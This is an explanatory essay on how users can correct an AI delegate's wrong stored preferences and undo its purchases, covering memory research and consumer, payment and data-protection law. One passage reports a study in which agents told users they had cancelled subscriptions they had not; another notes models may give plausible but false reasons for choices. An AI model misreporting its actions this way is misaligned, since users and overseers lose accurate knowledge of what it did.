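The longer Ana uses her delegate, the more entries compete with her correction. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with ten invented people. The longest histories cover three months and average 1,991 conversations and 1,171 changes to what the assistant should remember. More than a third of those changes are updates or deletions. The paper then tests how well systems recall facts, reason about them and make recommendations.

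Ordinary memory tests reward an answer for including the right information. This one also subtracts points for using information that is out of date:

score = share of current items included − λ × share of outdated items used,

where λ is the number of outdated items on the checklist divided by the number of all items, and the score can't fall below zero. Suppose an answer should reflect three current preferences and avoid one outdated one. If it reflects all three but also uses the outdated one, it scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. That is generous by Ana's standards, since a flight that meets three of her wishes and has a five-hour layover is still the wrong flight.

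Even so, the penalty lowered the six memory systems' scores by an average of 18.2 points out of 300 after a week of simulated use, and by 29.5 after three months. Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 wrong recommendations from the memory system that did best on that task. Outdated memory caused 16 of them, and incomplete retrieval of the user's preferences caused 7. In one, the system recommended a historical biography to a reader who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

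The sample is small, but the *STALE* results suggest one way a correction can fail to reach the model. When asked directly about an old fact, LightMem retrieved the newer remark among its top 20 results in 77.5% of cases, but ranked it first in only 5.2%. It ranked the old remark first in 88.2%. Memory tools often search for text that resembles the request, and a question about cycling resembles an old remark about cycling more than a newer one about a broken leg.

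### Following the correction

Old entries seem to do less harm when the memory is short, dated and entirely visible to the agent. Liu gave agents a log in which an entry such as "I don't need a nonstop flight" came before a newer one requiring a nonstop. The agents violated the newer requirement in 21% of runs, compared with 19% when the older entry was absent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even without the contradictory entry, they ignored a clear preference almost one time in five.

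Liu also tested corrections made during a task. When the user added a requirement after the agent's first action, the agent booked the option that met it in 53.8% of runs, compared with 9.1% without the message. Overall success was higher than in runs with no new requirement because the requirement ruled out the tempting alternatives and left only one suitable option, not because the agents were good at taking corrections. When the user only repeated the original requirement, which left those alternatives in place, overall success hardly changed.

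A checkout page's default selections can also override a user's preference. In Liu's bookings, an agent that left the extras field blank accepted whatever the page had selected. When the page pre-selected an extra that the user didn't want, agents bought it in 11.3% of bookings, compared with none when the box started empty. But among users who did want the extra, pre-selecting it cut the share who didn't get it from 40% to 22%.

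The user may not learn that an instruction failed. In 440 of the obstructed cancellations, the agent didn't cancel the subscription, and in 184 of those it told the user that it had. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, made 108 of these false reports, and nine of the 17 models cancelled every time. If Ana's delegate replies "Got it, no more long layovers", she should check that it actually avoids them.

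### Memory built to be corrected

One remedy is to store each preference with the information needed to revise it. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a language model to read a user's history and write records with four fields. After Ana's correction and a follow-up question about price, hers might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay up to 60 dollars to avoid a long layover | Ana's messages of 3 March | Her own trips | Active |
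| Always wants the cheapest fare | Bookings she made as a student | All flights | Superseded |

The evidence field shows where a claim came from and, if the source is dated, how old it is. The status field lets the system keep the old claim as history without using it.

In a test with 5,000 questions about long chat histories, a large Qwen model answered 53.7% correctly with these records, 48.9% with the best rival memory system and 56.9% with the history itself. A version trained to write plain sentences reached 52.4%, so the extra fields account for little of the gain.

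Lu and colleagues also tested the fields directly, with ten cases in which a user had replaced a preference and ten in which a user had withdrawn one. Two agents each answered nine of the replacement cases correctly. The records showed every withdrawal, but one agent respected it in only one case and the other in two. The sample is small, but it suggests that Ana should tell her delegate what she now wants, rather than only asking it to forget an old preference.

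Chao and colleagues propose a remedy, CUPMEM, which checks related old entries whenever new information arrives and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. It also checks connected topics, such as commuting after an injury. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on their own test from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the first two questions. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini averaged 37.5% on ordinary requests, well below Gemini's 63.0% without any memory tool. The "unknown" label may be especially useful for a delegate, because it marks the entries to ask the user about.

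### Profiles and logs the user can see

A correction is easier to make if the user can see what needs correcting. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Tasteply*, built a tool that shows a person's tastes in social media posts as a map. Each point stands for a taste that applies in one situation, such as reading for work, and the user moves a cursor between points to change the mix. A slider, γ, sets how much the person's general taste counts:

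score of a post = match with the current mix × (match with general taste)^γ.

If a post scores 0.8 for the current mix and 0.5 for general taste, its combined score is 0.8 when γ is 0, 0.4 when γ is 1 and 0.2 when γ is 2. Ana could use separate points for work trips and holidays, so that a correction to one wouldn't affect the other.

Only five people tried Tasteply, all researchers in human-computer interaction, and they used it for 15 minutes each. They readily sorted their interests by situation. One recalled that a niche interest from casual browsing on ordinary feeds had kept resurfacing in unrelated sessions. Another, who was looking for something specific, could barely distinguish nearby positions on the map.

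A profile still doesn't show which entry caused a particular booking. A decision log could, with lines such as "Chose the 240-dollar flight over the 275-dollar nonstop because of 'always wants the cheapest fare'." Ana could then correct the entry from the booking itself. But the logged reason has to be the real one, and a language model can write a plausible explanation after the fact. The software could test the stated reason by running the choice again without that entry. If the choice stays the same, the entry wasn't the deciding reason.

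The same method can test a correction. After Ana says "no long layovers", the delegate could rerun her last twelve trips and report which bookings would change. If none would, she learns before her next flight that the correction has failed somewhere.

### Time to undo

A delegate can also wait before making a choice final. In Liu's simulation, booking creates an order for review, and a separate confirmation charges the card. A company could put an undo period of, say, six hours between the two, like the "veto window" described earlier, so that Ana could cancel at no cost.

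The benefit depends on whether she uses the time and on what her objection changes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the line about cheap fares is wrong, a wrong booking costs her 25 dollars, and she objects to 12.6% of wrong bookings, as in the earlier example. The undo period is then worth

0.30 × 0.126 × 25 = 0.95 dollars

on one trip. If waiting raises the average fare by 3 dollars, it isn't worth having. But if her objection also corrects the model for ten such trips, it is worth about 9.50 dollars. The undo button should therefore ask whether she is rejecting this flight or all flights like it.

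### What steering costs the user

Ana's behaviour may also contradict her correction. She might say "no long layovers" and then spend her evenings looking at 40-dollar flights with long layovers. A delegate that learns from what she looks at could conclude that she didn't mean it.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models this problem mathematically. An algorithm recommends one of two items to maximise the time people spend. Some users get more value from item b but spend longer on the tempting item a. They decide deliberately whether to open an item, but impulsively how long to stay. To get more of b, they may have to refuse a, even though a also has some value to them.

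The hard case is when other users' behaviour pulls the algorithm so strongly toward a that occasional refusals don't shift its first recommendation. Shirali proves that such a user will then refuse a only if

planning horizon > value of b / (value of b − value of a).

The horizon is the number of interactions the user looks ahead. If b is worth 10 and a is worth 8, the horizon must exceed 5 for the user to gain by refusing a. If a is worth 9, it must exceed 10, because a smaller difference takes longer to make up for what the user loses by refusing. Users with shorter horizons keep accepting a.

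A button that costs the user a little effort to press can shorten the required horizon, because it lets them signal disinterest without refusing every time. With a small enough cost c, the condition becomes

planning horizon > (value of b − value of a × r + c) / (value of b − value of a),

where r is the usual time spent on b divided by the time spent on a. With values of 10 and 8, r = 0.5 and c = 1, the horizon only has to exceed 3.5.

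Shirali's result doesn't show how many corrections Ana would need to make. It assumes that users know what is good for them, and that the algorithm starts with an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and responds to it perfectly. It also concerns an algorithm designed to capture people's time, whereas a delegate is supposed to do what Ana wants. The result applies most closely to a delegate that treats her browsing as the best evidence of her taste. To teach it by behaviour alone, she would have to stop looking at bargains, which she enjoys, but a "don't learn from this" button would let her keep browsing.

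## Undoing a purchase the delegate made

Correcting the delegate improves Ana's later trips but doesn't undo the ticket that prompted the correction. Suppose she opens the notice an hour after her delegate has paid 240 dollars for the flight with the five-hour layover. To avoid the layover without losing the money, she needs a rule that cancels her contract with the airline or makes someone else bear the cost. Her position depends first on attribution, the legal rule that determines who is treated as having done what a delegate did.

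### Whose act the booking was

In the United States, the main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Its introduction says that machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a person reviewed the transaction. The official comments describe an "electronic agent" (a program that acts without a person's review) as a tool of whoever uses it, and people are generally responsible for the results of using their tools.

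Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can show in any manner. An airline could point out that the order came through Ana's account and that her card paid for it. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms, so it is no defence for Ana to say she never saw the flight.

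The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when certain conditions are met. But they also foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they expected courts might interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. That gives a court some room to treat a modern delegate differently. Still, it's hard to see why the airline should pay for what the delegate wrongly learned about Ana, since the airline sold an ordinary ticket and didn't know her views on layovers.

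A human travel agent who ignored Ana's instructions might also bind her to the ticket, but she could claim her loss from the agent. She can't sue a program, so her claim would be against the company that supplies it, and companies commonly limit their liability in their terms of service.

### A rule for slips of the finger

The Act does let people undo some mistakes. Suppose Ana books for herself, types "2" passengers instead of "1", and the airline's website takes her money without letting her check the order. Under section 10, she can undo the purchase. The Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error* requires that she promptly tell the airline once she learns of the mistake, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it. The airline can't remove this protection in its terms. The District of Columbia's version, reproduced by Justia,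 states this explicitly.

The rule doesn't help when Ana's own delegate misjudges her. It covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", in the words of the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. Ana's delegate, rather than Ana, dealt with the airline's system, and it ordered the flight it had selected. The section also concerns errors in a transmission between the parties, whereas this order reached the airline unchanged. Even if a court overlooked both problems, most airline websites show the flight times before payment, so the buyer has an opportunity to correct the order. The delegate had that opportunity but didn't recognize the mistake.

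Ana could argue that the delegate is the supplier's electronic agent, because it runs on the supplier's computers, and that she made her mistake in dealing with it. At most, this might release her from a badly worded instruction to the supplier, but the airline took no part in that exchange. The argument is weaker still if she gave no bad instruction and the delegate inferred from her student bookings that she always wants the cheapest fare.

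When the special rule doesn't apply, section 10 leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, allows one side's mistake to undo a contract only if the mistake concerns a basic assumption, materially affects the bargain, and isn't a risk the mistaken party bears. Enforcing the contract must also be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A layover that leaves Ana 25 dollars worse off is unlikely to qualify. She would have a much better case if the delegate bought twelve seats on one flight, all in her name, because the airline should have noticed the mistake.

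The meaning of "having reason to know" is less clear when both parties use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew or believed, found that he hadn't been aware of anyone's mistake, and refused to treat the trades as void. If trades at that price stand, so will the purchase of an ordinary fare with an unpopular layover.

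### Rules for purchases nobody expected

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 that is closer to Ana's problem. Under article 7, any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on applies first. Otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose (UNCITRAL, 2025). An unexpected result isn't enough to change this, so the booking is Ana's.

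Article 8 then limits what the airline can do with that booking. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the airline can't rely on it if two conditions hold:

- Ana could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The airline knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

Booking twelve seats for one passenger would probably satisfy both conditions, but the layover probably satisfies neither. Plenty of passengers choose a layover to save 35 dollars, so the airline has no reason to suspect a mistake. And if the delegate has already booked a dozen layovers, a court may find that Ana could reasonably have expected another, even if she never opened the notices. Her silence could be good evidence that she should have expected it, even though it is weak evidence that she likes layovers.

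Article 8 also makes an airline's knowledge more important. If Ana's delegate sent the requirement "no layover over three hours" along with its order, and the airline's system sold it a flight with a five-hour layover, she could argue that the airline should have noticed the conflict. But an order usually contains only a flight, a name and a payment.

The European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, completed its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in 2025. The principles and rules cover how companies design assistants and supply them to consumers, the contracts the assistants make, the supplier's liability to third parties, and the consumer's chance to object before a contract becomes binding.

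An objection at that stage would suit Ana better than article 8, because she wouldn't have to show that the airline should have known anything. She could refuse the layover just because she disliked it, but she would have to read the notice in time. In the earlier example, she objects to only 12.6% of wrong bookings, and a legal right to object wouldn't by itself make her read more notices.

Neither text is law. The UN General Assembly has recommended that countries consider UNCITRAL's model, but it takes effect only where a legislature enacts it. The European Law Institute can only offer its rules to lawmakers and companies. Ana can't claim rights under either text in court, although a judge might find the reasoning useful.

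### Fourteen days, but not for flights

People in the European Union can undo many online purchases more simply, because the EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets them withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts when goods are delivered or, for services, when the buyer enters the contract. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, while the buyer usually pays to return the goods. If Ana's delegate orders her a green jacket and she hates green, she can send it back without proving that anyone made a mistake.

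This right doesn't extend to her flight. The directive excludes passenger transport from most of its rules, and it gives no right to withdraw from hotel stays, car hire, catering or leisure services booked for a specific date or period. These exceptions make sense because an airline may not be able to resell a seat returned the day before departure, whereas a shop can usually resell a jacket.

The directive also excludes food that spoils quickly and goods made to the buyer's specifications. A suit cut to measurements in Ana's profile counts as made to her specifications, but a jacket that the delegate chose using her profile doesn't, because the shop sells the same jacket to everyone.

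A delegate could use these differences to decide when to ask. If it buys the jacket and then notifies Ana, she can still change her mind, so act-then-notify does little harm. A hotel booking for a fixed date may be cancellable only under the hotel's own policy, so propose-then-confirm is safer.

Since 19 June 2026, sellers who offer contracts through a website or app must also provide an online withdrawal function wherever the right of withdrawal applies. The buyer fills in or confirms a short statement, then presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal. The function must stay available throughout the withdrawal period, and the seller must acknowledge the request. This removes much of the effort that keeps buyers from undoing a bad purchase, and a delegate might be able to complete the process for its user.

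The right to withdraw helps Ana only if she notices the purchase in time. A parcel at the door is hard to miss, but she might not notice that the delegate has signed her up for an online language course. The 14-day withdrawal period for the course runs from the date of the contract and can end before she opens the notice. If the course starts within that period at her request and she then withdraws, she may owe for the part already provided.

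US law gives buyers no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day "cooling-off" rule covers sales at people's homes and certain temporary locations. Flights are an exception. For tickets bought directly from an airline at least a week before departure, a Department of Transportation rule has long required the airline to let customers either hold a fare for 24 hours without paying or cancel a booking within 24 hours without penalty. So if Ana's flight is a month away, she may avoid the 150-dollar change fee because she opened the notice within an hour. She would learn more from a notice that included "free to cancel until 3 p.m. tomorrow" than from one that gave only the fare.

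Even with a full refund, Ana may not be able to get the flight she wanted at the price available when the delegate booked. If the nonstop still costs 275 dollars, switching is worth 25 dollars to her, less her effort. If it has risen to 310, avoiding the layover would cost her 70 dollars, more than it is worth to her, so she should keep the booking.

### What the delegate's supplier owes

The airline did what it promised, so Ana may have a better claim against the company behind her delegate. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority partly addresses this question in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026. It tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide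 turnover, and the regulator may order it to compensate customers.

The guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a consumer's own agent buys the wrong thing from an innocent shop. In one similar example, a company's AI agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results should match the customer's criteria, and the company should disclose how much of the market it searched and how it ranks them. If the agent keeps including deals that don't match, the company should fix the problem quickly.

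Ana's flight shows how much this leaves out. The flight matches the criterion in her preference model, but the criterion is wrong. A company that checked only whether its results matched the stored profile would find no fault. To find the error, it would have to check whether the profile matched the customer, perhaps with the blind checks described earlier.

Ana may get further under ordinary British law, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. If she told the delegate "no long layovers" and the instruction disappeared from its memory, she could argue that the delegate's supplier didn't take reasonable care. The supplier could reply that the delegate's guess was reasonable if she never mentioned layovers. Her claim is strongest if she had already corrected the delegate, which is another reason to keep a dated record of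 what she said.

The EU's rules on digital services similarly require a service to match its contract and what consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the supplier normally has to fix it, and the customer may later be entitled to a lower price or to end the contract. Compensation for a bad ticket depends mainly on national law. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, so they won't help with a purely financial loss like Ana's.

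Any of these claims would be hard to pursue over 25 dollars. An hour spent writing to the supplier could be worth more to Ana than the money she would recover. Ten wrong bookings add up to 250 dollars, but she would have to recognise the pattern and show that one standing error caused them all. A regulator can look at thousands of customers at once, so it is better placed to act on small, recurring losses.

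### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It would cover AI agents, subscriptions, manipulative website design and addictive features, among other things.

The law professor Christoph Busch describes the agent rules as particularly important in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions in German. He says they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated buying decisions. Busch was also a lead author of the European Law Institute's rules, so he is well informed but hardly neutral about the idea. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues are more reserved in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). They include AI agents in a list of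 subjects for which we still need to consider whether the proposal would protect consumers well.

A proposed ban on certain manipulative designs may help delegates even where it doesn't mention them. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the ban would cover repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Liu's simulated websites used milder versions of these tactics, offering a discount or a pause before letting an agent cancel a subscription. A site with a simple way to refuse would be easier for both Ana and her delegate to use.

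Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves people to do too much to protect themselves. She is writing mainly about addictive features, which companies could leave on by default as long as they let users switch them off. Her objection would apply equally to a rule on agents that gave Ana controls she had to find and set herself.

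None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and they may change it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the regulation would apply 12 months after it entered into force. Any breach of the new digital obligations would automatically count as an unfair practice, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove separately that the conduct was unfair.

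### Why the bank may not refund it

Ana could ask her bank for a refund instead of the airline. Banks protect customers well against card thieves, but Ana gave her delegate permission to use her card, though not to make this particular purchase. Most payment rules have no separate category for that situation.

American debit-card rules show why a delegate's purchase can be hard to undo. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. A payment by someone the customer gave the card to does not count as unauthorised, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. Under the official commentary, the customer is fully liable when a relative or colleague who was given the card spends more than the customer allowed.

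A payment made by a delegate is hard to treat as unauthorised. If the delegate is Ana's tool, as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act suggests, she made the payment herself. If it is the supplier's agent, she gave the supplier access to her card. For credit cards, US law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. A shop that receives valid card details from Ana's delegate can't know that she told it to stay under 300 dollars.

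European rules leave slightly more room for argument. Under the EU's current payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A record that the card was used doesn't necessarily prove consent. Ana could therefore argue that her general permission never covered a purchase against her instructions. The bank would reply that she agreed to let the delegate pay and that the security checks worked.

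The directive also allows refunds of some payments that the customer did authorise. A refund is available if the seller initiated the payment, the customer hadn't agreed to an exact amount, and the amount was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to ask. This could help Ana if a hotel later charged her card for an unexpectedly large bill, but probably not if the delegate had accepted the exact price at the checkout.

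Card networks have their own dispute procedures, often called chargebacks, for problems such as fraud, missing goods, goods that don't match their description and subscriptions that continue after cancellation. Ana's layover is none of these, because the airline described the flight accurately and will fly it.

### What networks and suppliers promise

In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced payment systems for AI agents. Both promised to give approved agents credentials called tokens to use in place of the customer's card number, and to let the customer limit how an agent used its token. If Ana sets a limit of 300 dollars, the network can decline a 420-dollar hotel booking, so she doesn't have to seek a refund.

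Google's 2025 Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records called mandates. One kind records the user's approval of the exact items and price when the user is present, and another records the instructions under which the agent may buy when the user is away. A bank or shop can later compare the purchase with what the user signed.

If Ana's record included "no layover over three hours" and her delegate booked a five-hour one, she would have dated proof that the purchase broke her instructions. But if the delegate drafts the mandate from its preference model and she signs it without reading closely, a mistaken preference such as "always wants the cheapest fare" becomes a signed statement of her wishes. The airline can then use it against her when she disputes the purchase.

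Suppliers mostly promise users control before the purchase. Operator was designed to ask before submitting an order, and users can choose what a dot may do by itself. These promises matter, but once Ana taps "approve", she loses the legal argument that she authorised the agent but not this flight. If she approves without reading the details, her approval still protects the airline and the supplier, but it doesn't protect her.

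A supplier could promise to pay the change fee whenever its delegate ignored a recorded instruction, because both sides could check the record. Covering matters of taste would be riskier, since a customer who found a better flight could claim to dislike the one the delegate booked. The supplier could limit that risk by covering one reversal for each newly discovered preference, and only if the customer also corrected the preference model.

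### Four bad purchases

Renewals raise a further problem because the delegate may cause them by doing nothing. In the *Sofatutor* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer whose free trial turns into a paid subscription normally has only one right of withdrawal, at the start of the trial. The customer gets another if the seller didn't clearly explain that payment would follow. Busch reports that the Digital Fairness Act would require a reminder when a free trial ends and the customer's express confirmation before a paid contract begins. He criticises the proposal for leaving out trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro.

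In the US, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to disclose the terms of such subscriptions, get the customer's express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for reminders and for a new cooling-off period after some renewals.

The table applies these rules to four purchases. In each one, the seller delivers exactly what the delegate ordered.

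| Purchase | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Card or bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong item:** Ana asks for shoes in size 38 and the delegate orders size 48 | The shop's own returns policy | Withdrawal within 14 days of delivery | Cancellation within 14 days of delivery | Probably nothing, because the shop sent what the delegate ordered |
| **Wrong taste:** the delegate books the five-hour layover | Often free cancellation within 24 hours, then the fare's terms | The fare's terms | The fare's terms | Probably nothing, because the airline described the flight correctly |
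| **Overspending:** the delegate books a 420-dollar hotel despite a 300-dollar limit | The hotel's cancellation terms, or a claim against the supplier | The hotel's terms, or a claim that the delegate didn't work as promised | The hotel's terms, or a claim that the supplier lacked reasonable care | A limit on the agent's token could block the payment, but a refund afterwards is doubtful |
| **Unwanted renewal:** the delegate lets a free trial become a paid subscription | Cancellation, and a possible complaint if the seller hid the terms or made cancelling hard | Cancellation under the contract, with a new right to withdraw only if the seller explained the price badly | Cancellation under the contract, with reminders and cooling-off periods under the 2024 Act | The customer can stop later payments and dispute charges made after cancelling |

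## Rights over automated decisions and personal profiles

Even if Ana gets her money back for the layover, the line "always wants the cheapest fare" stays in the preference model and can lead to another bad layover. To change that line, she needs data protection law. If she lives in the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which puts duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use somebody's personal data. Here the controller is normally the company that supplies her delegate.

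### Is a booking an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions for this right to apply. There must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person.

If the delegate books a flight while Ana is asleep, the booking arguably meets all three conditions. No person reviewed the choice, and the booking binds her to a contract, which is a legal effect even if the sum is small. Merely giving her a ranked list of flights has no such effect.

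The main argument against applying article 22 of the GDPR here is that Ana isn't "subject to" a decision she asked for. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human involvement, where an organisation judges an applicant. Ana's delegate works for the person it profiles. The Court of Justice's leading rulings on article 22 concern credit scores, so it is still an open question whether the article covers a delegate like hers.

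Winning that argument wouldn't stop the bookings. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. The supplier agreed to book flights for Ana, and it could also ask for her consent when she signs up. But a supplier relying on contract or consent must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

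Human intervention makes sense when a bank has misjudged an applicant's income, because an employee can check the payslips. Ana's supplier, however, could only find out whether she minds five hours in an airport by asking her. Contesting the booking could still make the supplier review the line in her profile that led to it, but wouldn't cancel her contract with the airline.

### Does tapping "approve" take the decision outside the rule?

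Under propose-then-confirm, Ana is the human who takes part in the decision. The closest ruling is the Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

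The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* cites the finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Without this rule, the law would have a gap, because the lender often can't explain the score and the agency that produced it could say it had decided nothing.

Ana relies on her delegate in much the same way. In the earlier example, she let 87.4% of its wrong picks stand, so one could call the pick the real decision and her tap a formality. European regulators also say in their guidelines that a company can't avoid article 22 through token human involvement and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

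But Ana has that authority, and she knows her own tastes better than any employee does. The court was also protecting a loan applicant from a bank's reliance on a score, not protecting the bank from its own reliance on it. A judge would probably treat the booking as Ana's decision if the page showed her both flights. She would have a better case if it showed only one flight and an "approve" button. A supplier might therefore escape article 22 by adding a button, which would be a poor result because people are bad at checking routine requests.

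SCHUFA also settled an older dispute over whether Article 22 GDPR is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) had examined this question. The court read the article as a prohibition in principle, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. If the article covers delegates, the supplier must therefore have a valid exception before the first booking, whether or not Ana complains.

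### An explanation Ana could use

Article 15 lets people ask what data a company holds about them and get a copy. For decisions under article 22, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone operator that had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and, if necessary, correct it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

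The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over a formula isn't enough. If it invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. According to Thomas Helbing's summary of the ruling, this review can happen in private.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For Ana, the explanation might read: "If your profile had said you would pay 60 dollars to avoid a long layover, we would have booked the 275-dollar nonstop." This shows her which line of her profile to correct, and the supplier can verify the explanation by rerunning the choice, as with the decision log described earlier.

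If article 22 doesn't cover delegates, Ana may have no right to that explanation. She can still ask for a copy of her profile and check it for errors, but the copy won't show whether the delegate ignores a correct line.

### Can a taste be inaccurate?

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. An inferred taste is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers, the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts.

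Inaccuracy is harder to identify in an inference. The regulators' guidelines describe a medical system that places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. If the patient never develops the disease, the profile isn't necessarily wrong, because it only estimated a risk, but the patient may add a statement to it. Ana's delegate could hold several kinds of entry about the same trips.

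| Entry | Is it inaccurate? | What Ana can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "Took 12 flights with long layovers" | No | A note that the delegate chose them |
| "Always wants the cheapest fare" | Yes, because she would pay more to avoid a layover | A replacement |
| "70% likely to want the cheapest fare" | Perhaps not, if the estimate follows from the records | A statement of what she would pay |
| "Budget traveller" | Arguably, if it comes only from the wrong line | A separate correction |

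The first row matters because the delegate could relearn the wrong line from those records. The records are true, so Ana can't have them rewritten. A note of who chose the flights would complete the records and give the delegate a reason not to treat the flights as her choices.

Article 16 doesn't specify how an AI system must apply a correction. A supplier might add Ana's statement to her profile while the delegate keeps retrieving the old line. She could then rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires reasonable steps to keep data accurate for the purpose they serve. Because the data here are used to choose flights, a correction that the delegate doesn't use when choosing them arguably fails to meet that requirement. The supplier normally has a month to respond, which is often soon enough for the next trip if someone flies every two months.

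The right to object, in Article 21, is less useful. It applies to profiling that a company justifies by its own legitimate interests or a public task, but a delegate's supplier will more often rely on consent or its contract with the user. Ana can withdraw consent or end the contract, but she may then lose the delegate. If the supplier also uses the label "budget traveller" to send her advertisements, she has an absolute right to stop that use.

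### Rules that are changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. It would rewrite article 22, now framed as a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions, as a rule on when companies may make them. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision.

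The campaign group EDRi (2026) argues that the proposed change would allow automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions, and that human intervention could become a formality. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that member states had dropped the change. The member states' compromise text of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus*, still amended the article but put the person's right back at the beginning. Its preamble still accepted that a company may automate a decision that a human could make. The difference is small for Ana because her supplier probably already has a valid exception.

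The proposed limits on access requests could affect Ana more. The Commission wanted companies to be able to refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A supplier might accuse her of this if she requested her profile as evidence for a refund claim. The May text instead required the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right, for example by provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation, which is very different from asking why she keeps getting layovers.

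None of these changes is law. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

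Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced article 22 in UK law with four new articles on automated decisions about individuals, in force since February 2026. Companies can now make significant automated decisions on more legal grounds, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

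Under the British text, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. That wording suits Ana's case better than the EU's because the test depends on what the human contributed. A tap on an unread notice contributes very little, although it is unclear from the text whether the customer's own tap counts as human involvement at all.

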